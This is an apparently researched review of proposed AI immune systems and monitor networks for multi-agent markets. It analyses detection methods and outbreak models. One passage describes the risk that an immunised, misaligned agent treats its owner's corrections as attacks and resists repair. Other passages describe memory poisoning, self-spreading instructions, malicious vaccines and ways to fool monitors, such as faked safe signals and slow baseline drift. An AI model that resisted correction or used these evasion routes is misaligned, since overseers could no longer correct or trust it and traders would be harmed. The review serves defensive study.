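The most serious cases end with human judgment, which is consistent with ALIGN's main argument for AI monitors, that people are too slow, if isolation comes first. The network would isolate the seller within ALIGN's target of 15 to 30 seconds, and a person would decide the next day whether to repair, release or delete it. This works for an agent that sells tools, because a day without it does little harm. It works less well for an agent that balances a power grid or orders a hospital's medicines, where isolation could do as much damage as the suspected fault. ALIGN's overview has no separate procedure for agents like these.

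### The roadmap to 2035

ALIGN would reduce the human role in stages. In 2026 and 2027, software would detect problems and recommend responses, but people would make the decisions. From 2027 to 2032, the network would handle known threats automatically, people would stay involved in new kinds of cases, and the regional hubs would begin operating. From 2032 to 2035, the system would become almost fully autonomous.

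In 2027, the market's staff would receive an alert about the seller and a recommendation to isolate it. In 2030, the network would isolate the seller itself if it recognised the fraud, and would bring in a person if it did not. By 2034, the network would probably handle the seller alone whether or not it recognised the fraud, though a few of the most serious cases might still reach people through the last step of HADS.

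The plan is to establish trust in each phase before starting the next, which is sensible. However, the overview gives dates for the phases without setting a standard that the system must meet to move on, such as a maximum share of honest agents that the monitors may cut off. Without such a standard, a delay would be the only sign that something had gone wrong, and the organisations running the network would be under pressure to avoid delays.

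The last phase also adds the hardest work, which is detecting ethical deviation and watching for catastrophic acts by people as well as by AI systems. A stolen password is fairly easy to recognise, but people disagree about what is unethical, and they would have their smallest role in decisions just as the network started making these judgments. From the 2027–2032 period onward, ALIGN would also connect the network to standards that emerge among AI systems. Control of both the rules and their enforcement could therefore shift away from people during the same few years.

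All of this depends on companies and governments granting access. ALIGN wants edge sensors spread as widely as possible and regional hubs in geographically and politically diverse places, and it is looking for partners among companies that develop AI models. It has also published a proposal for Japan and the United Arab Emirates to deploy the system together. But a company might not want outsiders' sensors reading its agents' negotiations, and a government might refuse to let a foreign hub shut down agents on its territory. Participants in the 2025 discussion raised the similar problem of how to monitor opaque AI systems developed overseas, and stressed the importance of domestic data centres. These would give a country control over agents running on its own machines, but an agent that runs abroad and trades over the internet would remain beyond its control unless the host country also joined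 the system.

### The Agent-Native Immune System

Shen and colleagues object to defences that stay outside the agent. Suppose a buying agent pays a supplier $500. To a gateway that checks payments, the transaction looks the same whether a real invoice or a forged memory prompted it. Their Agent-Native Immune System would also examine the agent's reasoning, memory and requests to use tools. It has six layers:

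- **L0, the hardware trust root.** A chip stores the agent's identity and proves to other machines that nobody has replaced the agent or altered its software.
- **L1, barrier immunity.** Input filters, permission limits and sandboxes (sealed environments for running risky operations) apply before the model starts reasoning. A clever message cannot persuade the model to ignore them, because the model does not control them.
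- **L2, innate cognitive defence.** Fixed rules, descriptions of known attacks and comparisons with the agent's normal behaviour catch familiar problems almost instantly.
- **L3, adaptive tool defence.** When the agent meets an unfamiliar attack, the system produces a new defence against it.
- **L4, ecological governance.** The system audits the messages between agents and checks the chains of trust that connect them.
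- **L5, collective immunity.** Agents send one another the defences they have developed.

The layers exchange information. An attack on one of the agent's tools, detected at L3, might lead to a new defence for its reasoning at L2, and a warning from other agents at L5 might lead to tighter barriers at L1.

### Viruses and vaccines

Shen and colleagues define an agent virus as a set of four things, V = (A, T, P, E). A is the attack surface, meaning the part of the agent that the attack enters through: its reasoning, its memory, its tools or its contact with other agents. T is the ability that the attack damages. P is the payload, the harmful content itself. E is the exploitation mechanism, which takes the agent's state S together with the payload and produces a new state, S′:

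E: S × P → S′

Suppose an attacker plants three false records in the buying agent's memory, all praising a payment tool that the attacker runs. The attack surface is memory, the damaged ability is the choice of tools, and the payload is the three records. The agent is in state S while it prefers the market's own payment tool. It moves to S′ when it retrieves the records and starts to prefer the attacker's tool.

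This definition doesn't require the virus to copy itself. A single hidden line in a CV would count, even if the agent that read it never passed it on. Whether an attack copies itself matters for defence, because warning every other agent is urgent when it does and less urgent when the attacker has to repeat it by hand.

An agent vaccine also has four parts, W = (Vₜ, M, θ, λ). Vₜ is the virus or behaviour that the vaccine targets. M is the type of mechanism, θ contains the vaccine's specific rules or numbers, and λ is its scope, which can be one agent, a group or all agents. When the agent meets something that matches the target, the vaccine lets it pass, blocks it, quarantines it or raises an alert. A vaccine against the forged records might have a rule in θ that the agent must ignore any memory about payment tools that its owner has not signed.

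This definition is broad enough to include measures that security engineers already use, such as lists of approved tools. The design is more original in proposing that agents create, test and share such measures by themselves. Each vaccine also has to suit the part of the agent under attack, which is one reason the design has so many layers. A vaccine for the agent's reasoning, for example, does nothing against a malicious tool description.

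The most important choice is between rule-based and weight-based vaccines, which Shen and colleagues call non-parametric and parametric. A rule-based vaccine is an instruction, a filter or a permission setting outside the model. People can read it and remove it if it causes trouble. But an attacker may get around it, for example by spreading an attack over several messages. An attacker may also fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, until the instruction no longer fits.

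A weight-based vaccine works inside the model. One kind is a steering vector. Engineers give the model harmful and harmless prompts, record its internal activity at a chosen layer and compare the results to find a direction, s, that leads away from harmful reasoning. While the model runs, the system adds some of s to the activity h at that layer:

h ← h + αs

α sets the strength of the steering vector, which changes the model's activations but not its weights.

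The other main kind, a LoRA vaccine, does change the weights in use. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a common way to retrain a large model cheaply. Instead of storing a whole new table of weights, engineers store two much thinner tables, B and A, and add their product to the original table W₀:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are tables eight numbers wide, they contain 65,536 numbers together, or 1/256 as many. A vaccine of this size is easy to send to other agents, and an operator could load or remove it without restarting the system.

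Shen and colleagues expect weight-based vaccines to resist attacks that work through the wording of a prompt. This is plausible because an attacker cannot push a weight change out of the context window. But these vaccines take more work to make, and if engineers fit one too closely to past attacks, it may fail against new ones. They are also harder to supervise, because the owner of a buying agent could read a written rule about payment tools and see that it was too strict, but would learn nothing from reading the 65,536 numbers in a weight-based vaccine.

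According to Shen and colleagues, agents can reuse a steering vector if they have the same underlying model. If agents in a market run on a dozen different models, engineers would probably have to make a dozen versions. Identical agents would be protected fastest, but they are also the most likely to all fall to the same attack.

### Making and testing a vaccine

The system that produces vaccines has three parts, which Shen and colleagues adapted from research on agent harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, including its prompts, tools, memory and rules. The Self-harness searches the agent's records for signs of weakness, such as repeated attempts to use a tool without permission, and proposes small changes. The Meta-harness evaluates the proposals. The Auto-harness turns the approved ones into working code and installs them. The Self-harness then checks whether the changes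 help, and the cycle starts again.

Testing takes place in the Thymus Simulator, named after the organ that screens T cells. It runs each candidate vaccine, β, on a collection of harmless agent behaviour and calculates the Autoimmunity Rate:

AIR(β) = harmless actions blocked ÷ harmless actions tested

The vaccine passes only if this rate is below a limit τ, typically between 1% and 5%, and if the agent's reasoning stays about as consistent with its goal as before. A vaccine that blocks 60 out of 2,000 harmless actions, or 3%, would meet a 5% limit but not a 1% limit. If honest agents in the market carried out 100,000 similar actions a day, that vaccine would wrongly block 3,000 of them. Even a 1% limit would allow nearly 1,000 wrongly blocked actions a day, which might annoy many traders. Two vaccines that each block a different 3% of harmless actions would meet the 5% limit separately but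 could exceed it together by blocking 6%. Shen and colleagues also require any combination of LoRA vaccines to stay below the limit.

The test has some gaps. The formula counts only blocked actions, not quarantined ones, so a vaccine that quarantined every legitimate payment would have an Autoimmunity Rate of zero. Only the check on the agent's reasoning might reveal the problem. The collection of harmless behaviour also grows as the agent works. If the agent had been hijacked for a week without anyone noticing, that week's actions could enter the collection as normal, and the simulator would then penalise a vaccine for blocking them.

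A more serious gap is that the published algorithm tests a proposed change to the harness but not the weight change made from it. Once the simulator approves the harness change, the system converts it into a weight change, stores it and sends it to other agents. The weight change can affect behaviour that the original rule didn't. Each LoRA vaccine would carry a label with its Autoimmunity Rate, so Shen and colleagues may intend to test the converted version too.

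Agents that receive a vaccine would check a signature from the sender's hardware. Each vaccine would also have an expiry date, so that old defences do not build up. The signature proves where the vaccine came from, but not that it is safe. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent could distribute malicious vaccines, which would be an unusually effective attack because the other agents would install them themselves.

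They also describe the spread of viruses and vaccines with equations from epidemiology. Here S is the number of susceptible agents and I the number of infected ones, β is now the rate at which contact spreads the infection, and σ is the rate at which infected agents recover:

dI/dt = βSI − σI

An outbreak therefore shrinks once S falls below σ/β, so vaccination can stop it without reaching every agent. The equation for vaccinated agents needs more work because agents whose protection has worn off disappear from the model instead of becoming susceptible again, and some newly vaccinated agents appear without leaving any other group. The paper contains no simulation with these equations and no values for the rates.

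The paper by Shen and colleagues contains no experiments either. They cite attack results from other researchers and describe their own work as a conceptual framework, with tests of the vaccines still under way. They expect that checking every step of an agent's reasoning could make it too slow for some uses. They also warn that constant vaccination may push attackers to adapt, as antibiotics do with bacteria, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when an agent's defences block something harmless.

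A further risk, which Shen and colleagues admit, is that an immunised agent with poor alignment might put its own preservation ahead of human welfare. The design treats changes to an agent's goals as a threat to its health. If those goals were bad from the start, the agent could mistake its owner's attempt to correct them for an attack, and its defences against hijacking might also make it harder to repair.

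### Kurishita's federation of guardian agents

Kurishita's framework begins with the Dynamic Policy Layer (DPL), which checks the behaviour of a single AI model in real time. Kurishita argues in *DPL* that this is too narrow for a world with billions of agents and many owners, some of whom would never install it. He therefore adds AI Domains, which are physical, digital or organisational zones where every agent follows the same policies. The wholesale market could be one domain and a hospital's computer network another.

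A separate body, the Global Rapid Response and Intelligence Network (GRRIN), would deal with rogue agents outside the domains. Kurishita calls it a decentralised immune system. Its specialised agents would detect and contain rogue agents and share information about them. He says these specialised agents would have limited powers and would not be law enforcement. But containing a rogue agent could mean interfering with a computer whose owner never agreed to the rules, which may be illegal.

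A Federation of Ethical Agents would govern both the domains and GRRIN. Kurishita considers human supervisors too slow, too few and too easy to manipulate, so AI agents would do most of the supervision. They would check one another's conclusions and be diverse to reduce shared biases. He bans full autonomy for agents inside the domains, but the federation would treat human input as one weighted contribution among others, and people could not use theirs to bypass the process. The supervised agents would therefore face stricter limits than the AI agents supervising them, which could outweigh a human objection. ALIGN, by contrast, makes human judgment the last step for the most serious threats.

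The framework would start with an internal trial, move to trusted partners, expand by offering incentives and eventually cover most of the world. Kurishita lists "Who Watches the Watchmen?" among the unsolved problems, along with privacy, geopolitics and the security of the network. The chapter *Setup and Implementation* gives technical instructions using a dummy model in a secure data centre, and describes the implementation as conceptual.

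### The designs compared

Only the ALIGN proposal has had a public test. The test, a competition on bitgrit's website to find harmful conversations between AI agents, covered only the edge sensors' task.

| | ALIGN | Shen and colleagues | Kurishita |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the monitors sit** | Around agents, in local, regional and global layers | Inside each agent, with links to other agents | In each AI Domain, with a separate network for threats outside |
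| **What they see** | Behaviour logs, resource use, communications and code history | Reasoning, memory, tool use and messages between agents | Agents' behaviour inside domains, and signs of rogue agents outside them |
| **Who may act** | Local guardians at once; regional hubs by vote | The agent's own immune system | The policy layer inside domains; GRRIN outside them, under the federation |
| **Role left to humans** | All decisions at first, then new kinds of cases, then very few | No approval step in the vaccine cycle | A weighted contribution, with more direct control possible in some domains |
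| **State of testing** | One competition, in April and May 2026, for the edge sensors only | No experiments reported | A conceptual blueprint with a dummy model |

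## How would the monitors recognise harmful behaviour?

All three designs rely on monitors that can tell harmful agents from harmless ones. The oldest method compares behaviour with a record of what is normal and treats any difference as suspicious. Much new behaviour is harmless, so later researchers looked for signs of damage instead. Monitors for language-model agents would probably need both methods, and a way to measure what the agents write. But harmful agents are likely to be rare, so even an accurate detector may flag far more harmless agents than harmful ones.

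### Negative selection

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues used negative selection, the method modelled on the thymus, to detect changes in files (*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, 1994). Somayaji describes this in *Learning from the Immune System* as the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

The program splits the protected data into strings of equal length and generates random strings of the same length. It discards any random string that matches the data and keeps the rest as detectors. It then regularly compares the data with the detectors. No detector matched the original data, so a match means that the data has changed.

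Two strings match if they agree in at least r neighbouring positions. In an example from the paper, the strings are four bits long, r is 2, and the protected strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The candidate 1100 fails because it ends in two zeros, as 0000 does. The candidate 1101 becomes a detector because it never agrees with a protected string in two neighbouring positions. If a virus later changed 0000 to 1100, the detector would match the new string in the first three positions and raise the alarm. It would miss a change to 1000, so the system needs several detectors.

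The number it needs depends on p, the probability that two random strings match. If the strings have l symbols from an alphabet of m, then approximately

p ≈ m⁻ʳ × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

For strings of 32 bits that must agree on eight neighbouring bits, this gives p = 13/256, or about 0.051, compared with an exact value of 0.0502. A set of N detectors misses a random change with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so 46 detectors miss about 9.4% of random changes. In theory, this miss rate does not depend on how much data the detectors protect.

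Finding the detectors is the hard part. If there are S normal strings, a random candidate survives with probability (1 − p)ˢ, so the program has to generate about N/(1 − p)ˢ candidates. With eight normal strings, it needs about 70 candidates to find 46 detectors. With 100, it needs about 7,900, or 8,400 using the approximate value of p. With 1,000, it would need about 10²⁴, but only 4.3 billion 32-bit strings exist, so there would almost certainly be no valid detector to find.

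A stricter matching rule avoids this. If strings must agree on 16 neighbouring bits, p falls to about 0.00014, and 1,000 normal strings eliminate only about an eighth of the candidates. But each detector detects far fewer changes, so the system needs nearly 17,000 of them to keep the miss rate at 10%.

Forrest and colleagues tested the theory on random strings and found it slightly optimistic. With 128 normal strings, 46 detectors missed 15.7% of changes. Timid, a real virus, was much easier to catch because it changes many strings at once. It rewrites the first five bytes of a DOS program and adds 300 bytes at the end. Ten detectors, matching on nine bits, caught it in every test.

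Giving each computer its own detectors also lowers the risk of missing a change. If each of two computers misses a change 10% of the time and their detectors are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time.

The more serious limits for AI agents are that the method cannot detect deletions, needs clean data at the start, and works best on data that stay the same. Forrest and colleagues also point out that an attacker could build a virus entirely from pieces of the original program in a different order, and no detector would match it. To counter this, they suggest cutting the data into pieces of a different length on each computer. A dishonest agent in the wholesale market could similarly commit a theft using only normal steps, such as reading an order, looking up an account and sending a payment.

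### The scaling problem

In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, Kim and Bentley tried the method on real network traffic. They described each connection with 33 fields, such as its duration and number of packets, and divided the range of most fields into ten parts. When they required four neighbouring fields to match, the program ran for a day without finding one valid detector. So they required nine, which made detectors easier to find but meant that each one matched a much narrower range of connections.

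The program took about 20 hours to generate 1,000 detectors. These caught less than 16% of the connections in each of four simulated attacks and wrongly flagged about 13% of normal connections. The test included only 38 normal connections, so the 13% figure is rough, but the detectors clearly could not separate attacks from normal traffic.

Kim and Bentley estimated that catching 80% of intrusions would take 643,775,165 detectors and about 1,429 years of computing. The formula they cite gives about 71 million detectors with their settings, so the published number appears to be an arithmetic error. Even 71 million detectors would have taken their computer about 160 years, and the data covered less than 20 minutes of traffic. Computers are far faster now, but an agent's conversations are also far more complicated than traffic data with 33 fields.

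They concluded that negative selection should filter out bad detectors that some other method has produced. Shen and colleagues use it in much this way, since their Thymus Simulator only screens vaccines the system has already proposed.

Other researchers tried to reduce the computation that detectors require. *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the last decade* (2021) describes a move from strings to real numbers, where a detector covers every point within a certain distance of its centre. One popular version, V-detector, varies this distance so that a few large detectors can cover open space while small ones fill the gaps near normal data. But *Going back to our roots*, a review of immune-inspired computing, cites a comparison in which a one-class support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method that draws a boundary around normal examples, did as well or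 better.

The "negative" part of negative selection also adds less than the analogy suggests. The opposite method, positive selection, keeps detectors that match normal data and flags anything that none of them match. *Implementing Immune Repertoire Models Using Weighted Finite State Machines* (2023) reports that, for several common matching rules, the two methods classify strings identically if each uses every possible detector. Random subsets of detectors can give different results. A monitor with enough memory could therefore store normal behaviour and measure how far new behaviour departs from it.

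### Danger theory

A monitor that relies on a stored definition of normal behaviour works badly when that behaviour changes. *Artificial Immune Systems* (2010) notes that negative selection learns its definition of normal once and never updates it, which can produce enough false alarms to cripple a system. The paper suggests that the method suits only small problems where normal behaviour is unlikely to change. It therefore fits an agent market poorly, because such a market is large and its normal behaviour changes.

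Danger theory offers a different test. Its chief advocate, the immunologist Polly Matzinger, argues that the immune system responds to signs of damage rather than to foreignness as such. A cell that dies in an uncontrolled way spills its contents, which act as danger signals, while a cell that dies on schedule produces safe signals. Aickelin and Cayzer (2002), in *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems*, asked whether computer defences could use this idea. Immunologists had not settled whether the theory was true, and Aickelin, Bentley and colleagues (2003), in *Danger Theory*, called it "a topic of hot debate", but engineers can still use the idea even if it turns out to be wrong about the body.

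Under danger theory, the monitors in the market would have no reason to act against a seller that halves its prices, as long as its customers receive their goods and nobody complains. They would treat missing deliveries, disputed payments and locked accounts as danger signals, even if the seller responsible was behaving as it always had.

The dendritic cell algorithm imitates the body's dendritic cells, which collect material from tissue and present it to T cells, together with chemical signals that show whether the tissue was damaged. The algorithm's artificial cells collect names, such as those of the sellers trading at a particular moment, and measure what is happening around them, without examining whether any seller looks unusual.

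The cells respond to three kinds of signal. The strongest, called a PAMP after the microbial structures that innate receptors detect, is a reliable sign of trouble. *Detecting Danger* (2010) uses a high rate of network errors as the PAMP for detecting scanning, in which an intruder probes computers for a way in. Danger signals are weaker evidence, suggesting an attack without proving it. Safe signals count against raising an alarm.

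In *Dendritic Cells for Anomaly Detection* (2010), each unit of danger adds 1 to a cell's "mature" (danger) score. Each unit of safety subtracts 3 from that score and adds 3 to a "semi-mature" (safety) score. Suppose a cell in the market has measured eight units of danger, one of safety and no PAMPs. Its mature score is 8 − 3 = 5 and its semi-mature score is 3, so it marks every seller on its list as seen in danger. With four units of safety instead of one, the scores would be −4 and 12, and it would mark them all as safe. Another factor can strengthen or weaken the signals, as inflammation does in the body.

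The signals also add to a separate total. When that total passes a threshold, the cell stops collecting and reports its result. Each seller's final score is the proportion of reports on it that indicated danger. If 20 cells collected a seller's name and 15 of them reported danger, the score is 0.75.

The averaging is necessary because a cell marks everyone on its list, including honest sellers who were trading when payments went missing. An honest seller should also appear on many lists from quiet periods, which would lower its score. But a seller that trades only in the busiest hour, when fraud is also most common, could get a high score just because of when it trades.

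The algorithm's developers tested it on computer networks. *Dendritic Cells for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2010) used port scans, which look for open connections on a machine. *Dendritic Cells for SYN Scan Detection* (2010) used a related type of scan, and *Sensing Danger* (2008) used ping scans, which look for machines that respond. Scanning tends to produce errors that a computer can count, but fraud between agents may not.

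Danger theory would reduce some false alarms, but it has weaknesses. Many danger signals appear only after someone has been hurt, which is too late if an agent can empty every account in one transfer. An attacker could also fake safe signals. With the weights above, one unit of false reassurance, such as a batch of invented reviews from satisfied customers, cancels three units of real danger. Danger theory also relies on victims showing some sign of harm, and customers who pay a cartel's prices may never know that they should complain.

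### Baselines for language-model agents

A behavioural baseline is a record of how an agent, or a group of similar agents, normally acts. Shen and colleagues include baselines in their agent's innate defences but give no method for building them. The edge sensors in the ALIGN proposal would need baselines too.

When a computer can count a behaviour, a monitor can simply check how far each count is from the average. Suppose the tool supplier's agent sends an average of 40 messages an hour, with a standard deviation of 15. An hour with 70 messages is two standard deviations above the average, which will happen now and then. An hour with 300 is more than 17 standard deviations above it and deserves a closer look.

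The meaning of a message is harder to measure. Engineers can use an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model produces for a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of similarity between two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If a seller's typical message has the embedding (4, 3) and a new one has (3, 4), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, so the messages are very similar. If the new message has the embedding (−3, 4), the cosine is 0, and a monitor might flag the message.

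Comparing embeddings would help catch an attacker who rewords an old trick, because the new wording should have a similar embedding, but it would not help with a message that is harmful only in context. "Please confirm your account number so that we can refund you" has the same embedding whether an honest seller or a thief sends it. To tell them apart, a monitor has to find out whether the customer was owed a refund and whether the money arrived.

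Someone also has to choose what to compare an agent with. Comparing it with its own past may reveal a sudden hijacking, but if the agent was misaligned from the start, its baseline already includes misconduct. Comparing it with other sellers might expose that agent, but would also raise more false alarms about honest businesses with unusual habits. If all the sellers run on the same model and share the same fault, none of them will stand out.

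Baselines also go out of date. If an owner installs a new model, the agent might start writing longer messages and negotiating differently. If the baseline never changes, the monitors will keep raising false alarms about this agent. If it adjusts automatically, an attacker can shift it gradually, for example by having the agent ask for slightly more personal information every week.

Engineers who keep agent systems running face a similar problem, and some of their tools may help the monitors. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of this work, describes anomaly detection as a way to identify which agent went wrong, and at which step, before anyone looks for the cause. In the market, this could distinguish a dishonest seller from a payment agent that only followed its instructions.

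*AgentForesight* (2026) tries to do this while the agents are still working. Its model, AgentForesight-7B, audits a group of agents to predict failure early enough for someone to intervene. On two sets of recorded runs, it performed up to 19.9% better than leading commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its error in locating the faulty step was a third of theirs.

These results suggest that a specialised monitor can detect problems before a task is finished. But the model detects signs that an agent is failing at its task, and an agent that sets out to steal money may show none if it plans well and uses its tools correctly. A monitor trained on agents that get confused or lose track of their task may therefore miss one that is competent and dishonest.

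### The base-rate problem

When most agents are honest, even a very good detector can flag more honest agents than deviant ones. If 1,000 of a million agents (0.1%) are deviant, a detector with 99% sensitivity catches 990 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest agents. Only 9% of the 10,980 flagged agents are then deviant.

Perfect sensitivity would add just ten correct flags, so most of the improvement has to come from lowering the false-positive rate. The table shows the effect of changing that rate while sensitivity stays at 99%.

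| **False-positive rate** | **Honest agents flagged** | **Deviant agents flagged** | **Share of flagged agents that are deviant** |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 49,950 | 990 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 990 | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 990 | 49.8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 990 | 90.8% |

The Autoimmunity Rate that Shen and colleagues propose is a false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that a vaccine blocks. Their typical limit of 1% to 5% corresponds to the two worst rows of the table. The rate doesn't account for how rare attacks are, so a vaccine could pass the test even if more than nine in ten of the actions it blocked were harmless. The same vaccine would be much more useful during an outbreak, when perhaps a third of the agents were infected.

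The rate is also per action, and agents take many actions. If a vaccine wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions at random, an honest agent that takes 100 actions a day has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block each day. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so a seller with an unusual but legitimate business might be blocked constantly while an ordinary seller might never be blocked.

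ALIGN aims to detect and neutralise dangerous behaviour within 15 to 30 seconds, which implies frequent checks. One check every 30 seconds is 2,880 a day for each agent. If errors were independent, keeping the share of honest agents flagged each day to 1% would allow only about one false alarm in 290,000 checks. To be 95% confident that a detector was this reliable, its developers would have to run about 860,000 harmless checks without a single false alarm.

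A second check can remove most false accusations. If another detector with the same accuracy examined the 10,980 flagged agents, it would flag about 980 deviant agents and 100 honest ones again, so about 91% of the remaining accusations would be correct. This works only if the two detectors make mistakes independently, and detectors built on similar models may make the same mistakes.

The right limit also depends on what happens to a flagged agent. Asking 9,990 honest sellers to explain themselves would be a nuisance, but disconnecting them could ruin their owners. The Autoimmunity Rate counts a delayed advertisement and a blocked order for a hospital's medicines equally. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a very low limit could leave an agent open to attack, that a high one could paralyse it, and that formal methods for setting the limit are underdeveloped.

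### Three health scores

Shen and colleagues also want to measure an agent's condition continuously, as a doctor might monitor a patient's temperature. They propose two scores for individual agents and one for a group.

The Cognitive Consistency Score (CCS) is the proportion of an agent's reasoning steps that are logically consistent with its declared goal. If a buying agent takes 20 steps towards finding a cheap supplier and two of them are about sending its owner's password to a stranger, its score is 18/20, or 0.9. The score could reveal a clumsy hijacking. It is of little use for judging whether the goal is acceptable, since an agent told to raise sales by any means could reason its way to fraud and still get a perfect score. Relying on the score also means assuming that the agent's written reasoning shows how it really reached its decision.

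The Behavioral Legitimacy Index (BLI) measures whether the agent has permission for what it does. Each use of a tool has a weight, w, that reflects how sensitive it is:

BLI = total weight of authorised actions ÷ total weight of all actions

For example, an agent might look up nine products, with a weight of 1 each, and make one unauthorised transfer, with a weight of 10. Nine out of ten actions were authorised, but the BLI is only 9/19, or 0.47. The weighting is sensible because it stops an agent from hiding a serious breach among trivial actions. However, it doesn't help when an agent misuses a permission it has, so if the owner authorised transfers and a forged invoice led the agent to pay a thief, the BLI would be a perfect 1.

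The group score, the Ecological Order Coefficient (EOC), has a more basic flaw. It measures how much health varies within a group of agents:

EOC = 1 − σ/μ

μ is the group's average health score and σ is the standard deviation. When the EOC falls below a critical level, the system is supposed to make and distribute vaccines faster.

If three healthy agents each score 0.9 and a fourth, which an attacker has compromised, scores 0.5, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the EOC is 0.78. If the attacker has compromised all four agents and each scores 0.5, the average is lower, but the standard deviation is zero. The EOC is then 1, the same as for a group in which every agent is perfectly healthy.

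During an outbreak, the EOC would therefore fall as the first agents became infected and rise again as the infection reached the last ones. The system might relax its defences just as the attacker took over the whole group. This is most likely among agents built on the same model, because the same attack would tend to affect them equally. The average health score would reveal the problem in this example, so the simplest remedy is to set a minimum for the average as well.

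Shen and colleagues have not tested whether any of the three scores falls before an agent does something harmful.

### The Detection Challenge

The AI Immune System: Detection Challenge, the first public test of the ALIGN proposal, ran from 1 April to 31 May 2026. The ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter organised it with bitgrit and Kentaro Inui, a professor of natural language processing at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Participants trained models on labelled conversations between AI agents, then used them to classify other conversations as harmful (TRUE) or harmless (FALSE).

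The organisers chose conversations in which the danger was hidden in ordinary language, so that searching for suspicious words would not be enough. They also labelled coordination as harmless if it benefited everyone involved, including people. In the wholesale market, an agreement between two sellers to share a delivery lorry and pass on the savings would be harmless, but an agreement to keep prices high would not. Both conversations might be friendly discussions of costs, and a detector that treated all cooperation as suspicious would wrongly flag the first.

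The rules made the task fairly realistic for edge sensors, which have to be cheap enough to run in large numbers. According to bitgrit, entries had to work on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. Participants could use open models such as Llama but not commercial services such as GPT or Claude, and they could not add outside data. But the task was narrower than an edge sensor's real job, because participants had only conversations to classify, while a sensor might also have payment records, resource use and code history.

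The labels are harder to judge. The organisers say that a careful human reviewer might miss some of the threats, so reading the conversations would not be enough to label them reliably. Agents with secret harmful instructions could generate the conversations instead, but then a conversation might be labelled harmful even if the agent never acted on its instructions. Outsiders cannot easily check the labels, because participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and delete the data afterwards.

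The organisers planned to announce the winners on 30 June and offered $3,000 in prizes. Their description of the competition, written before it closed, gives neither detection rates nor the proportion of harmful conversations in the test. Any score would be hard to interpret without that proportion. If half of the conversations were harmful, 99% of those flagged by a detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would be harmful. If the same detector were used in a market where one agent in 1,000 was deviant, 9% of the agents it flagged would be deviant.

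## Can harmful behaviour be contained before it spreads?

Catching a dishonest selling agent does little good if its customers' agents have already started to behave the same way. Whether monitors can prevent this depends on how fast the behaviour spreads and how fast the monitors respond. Defences have slowed or reversed outbreaks in simulations, but the one with the most detailed results worked only after the infection had reached most agents. Almost all the tests also start with an attack or a planted fault, so they provide little evidence about agents whose own aims are harmful.

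### How an outbreak grows

Harmful behaviour can spread through ordinary teamwork between AI agents. The blog post *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other* describes *Mind Viruses*, a study in which Vassilis Papadopoulos and colleagues designed instructions to persist and spread among agents. If one agent saves such an instruction in shared notes, the next agent to read them may follow it and pass it on. The researchers tested a small team of agents working on the same code and a chain of agents that met briefly before losing their short-term memory. This was an experiment rather than a real attack, but it suggests that restarting an infected agent may not cure it, because the agent may read the notes again.

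Like Shen and colleagues, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, model this kind of spread with an equation from epidemiology, which they take from earlier work by Gu and colleagues. Agents talk in pairs, and in each round half of them ask questions and half answer. Let r be the share of agents that are infected, β the probability that an infected questioner infects its partner, and γ the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Then

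dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

The first term counts new infections. A pair has an infected questioner and a healthy responder with probability r(1 − r), and the equation divides by two because there are half as many pairs as agents. The second term counts recoveries.

At the start of an outbreak, r is tiny, so 1 − r is almost 1 and the equation becomes dr/dt ≈ (β/2 − γ)r. The outbreak therefore grows if β is greater than 2γ and dies out if β is smaller. A growing outbreak levels off when new infections equal recoveries, at r = 1 − 2γ/β.

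Suppose 10% of the agents in the wholesale market are infected, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. In the next round, 3.6% of all agents catch the infection and 1% recover, so the infected share rises to 12.6% and keeps rising until it reaches 75%. If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.2 instead, 1.35% catch the infection and 2% recover, so the share falls to 9.35% and continues towards zero.

In the model, monitors would have to push the recovery rate above 0.4 to end the first outbreak by cleaning infected agents. One infected agent in ten recovers without help each round, so the monitors would have to find and clean roughly another three in ten every round. Alternatively, they could shrink the outbreak by making more than 75% of agents immune. Combining cleaning and immunity would require less of each.

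These figures assume that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. In a real market, thousands of buyers might use the same few payment agents, and an infected payment agent would reach far more partners than the equation predicts. But it would also be clear which agents to monitor most closely.

### Is 15 to 30 seconds fast enough?

A simple calculation shows what ALIGN's target of 15 to 30 seconds would achieve. If one agent is infected at the start and the number doubles every d seconds, the number after t seconds is

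N = 2^(t/d)

If the number of infected agents doubles every two seconds, one becomes about 180 in 15 seconds and about 33,000 in 30. In a market of 4,000 agents, growth would slow as fewer healthy agents remained. If none recovered, about 170 agents (4%) would be infected after 15 seconds and about 3,600 (89%) after 30. A response at the fast end of ALIGN's range would limit the damage to a small incident, but one at the slow end would come after the market had collapsed.

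Nobody has measured the doubling time in a real economy of AI agents, and ALIGN gives two descriptions that imply very different times. It says a deviant agent could spread "across hundreds of systems in seconds", but its example of a cascade reaches 50 or more systems in tens of seconds. The table uses 200 systems in ten seconds for the first description and 50 systems in 30 seconds for the second, and it ignores any limit on the number of agents.

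| **Doubling time** | **Infected after 15 seconds** | **Infected after 30 seconds** |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.3 seconds (200 systems in 10 seconds) | about 2,800 | about 8 million |
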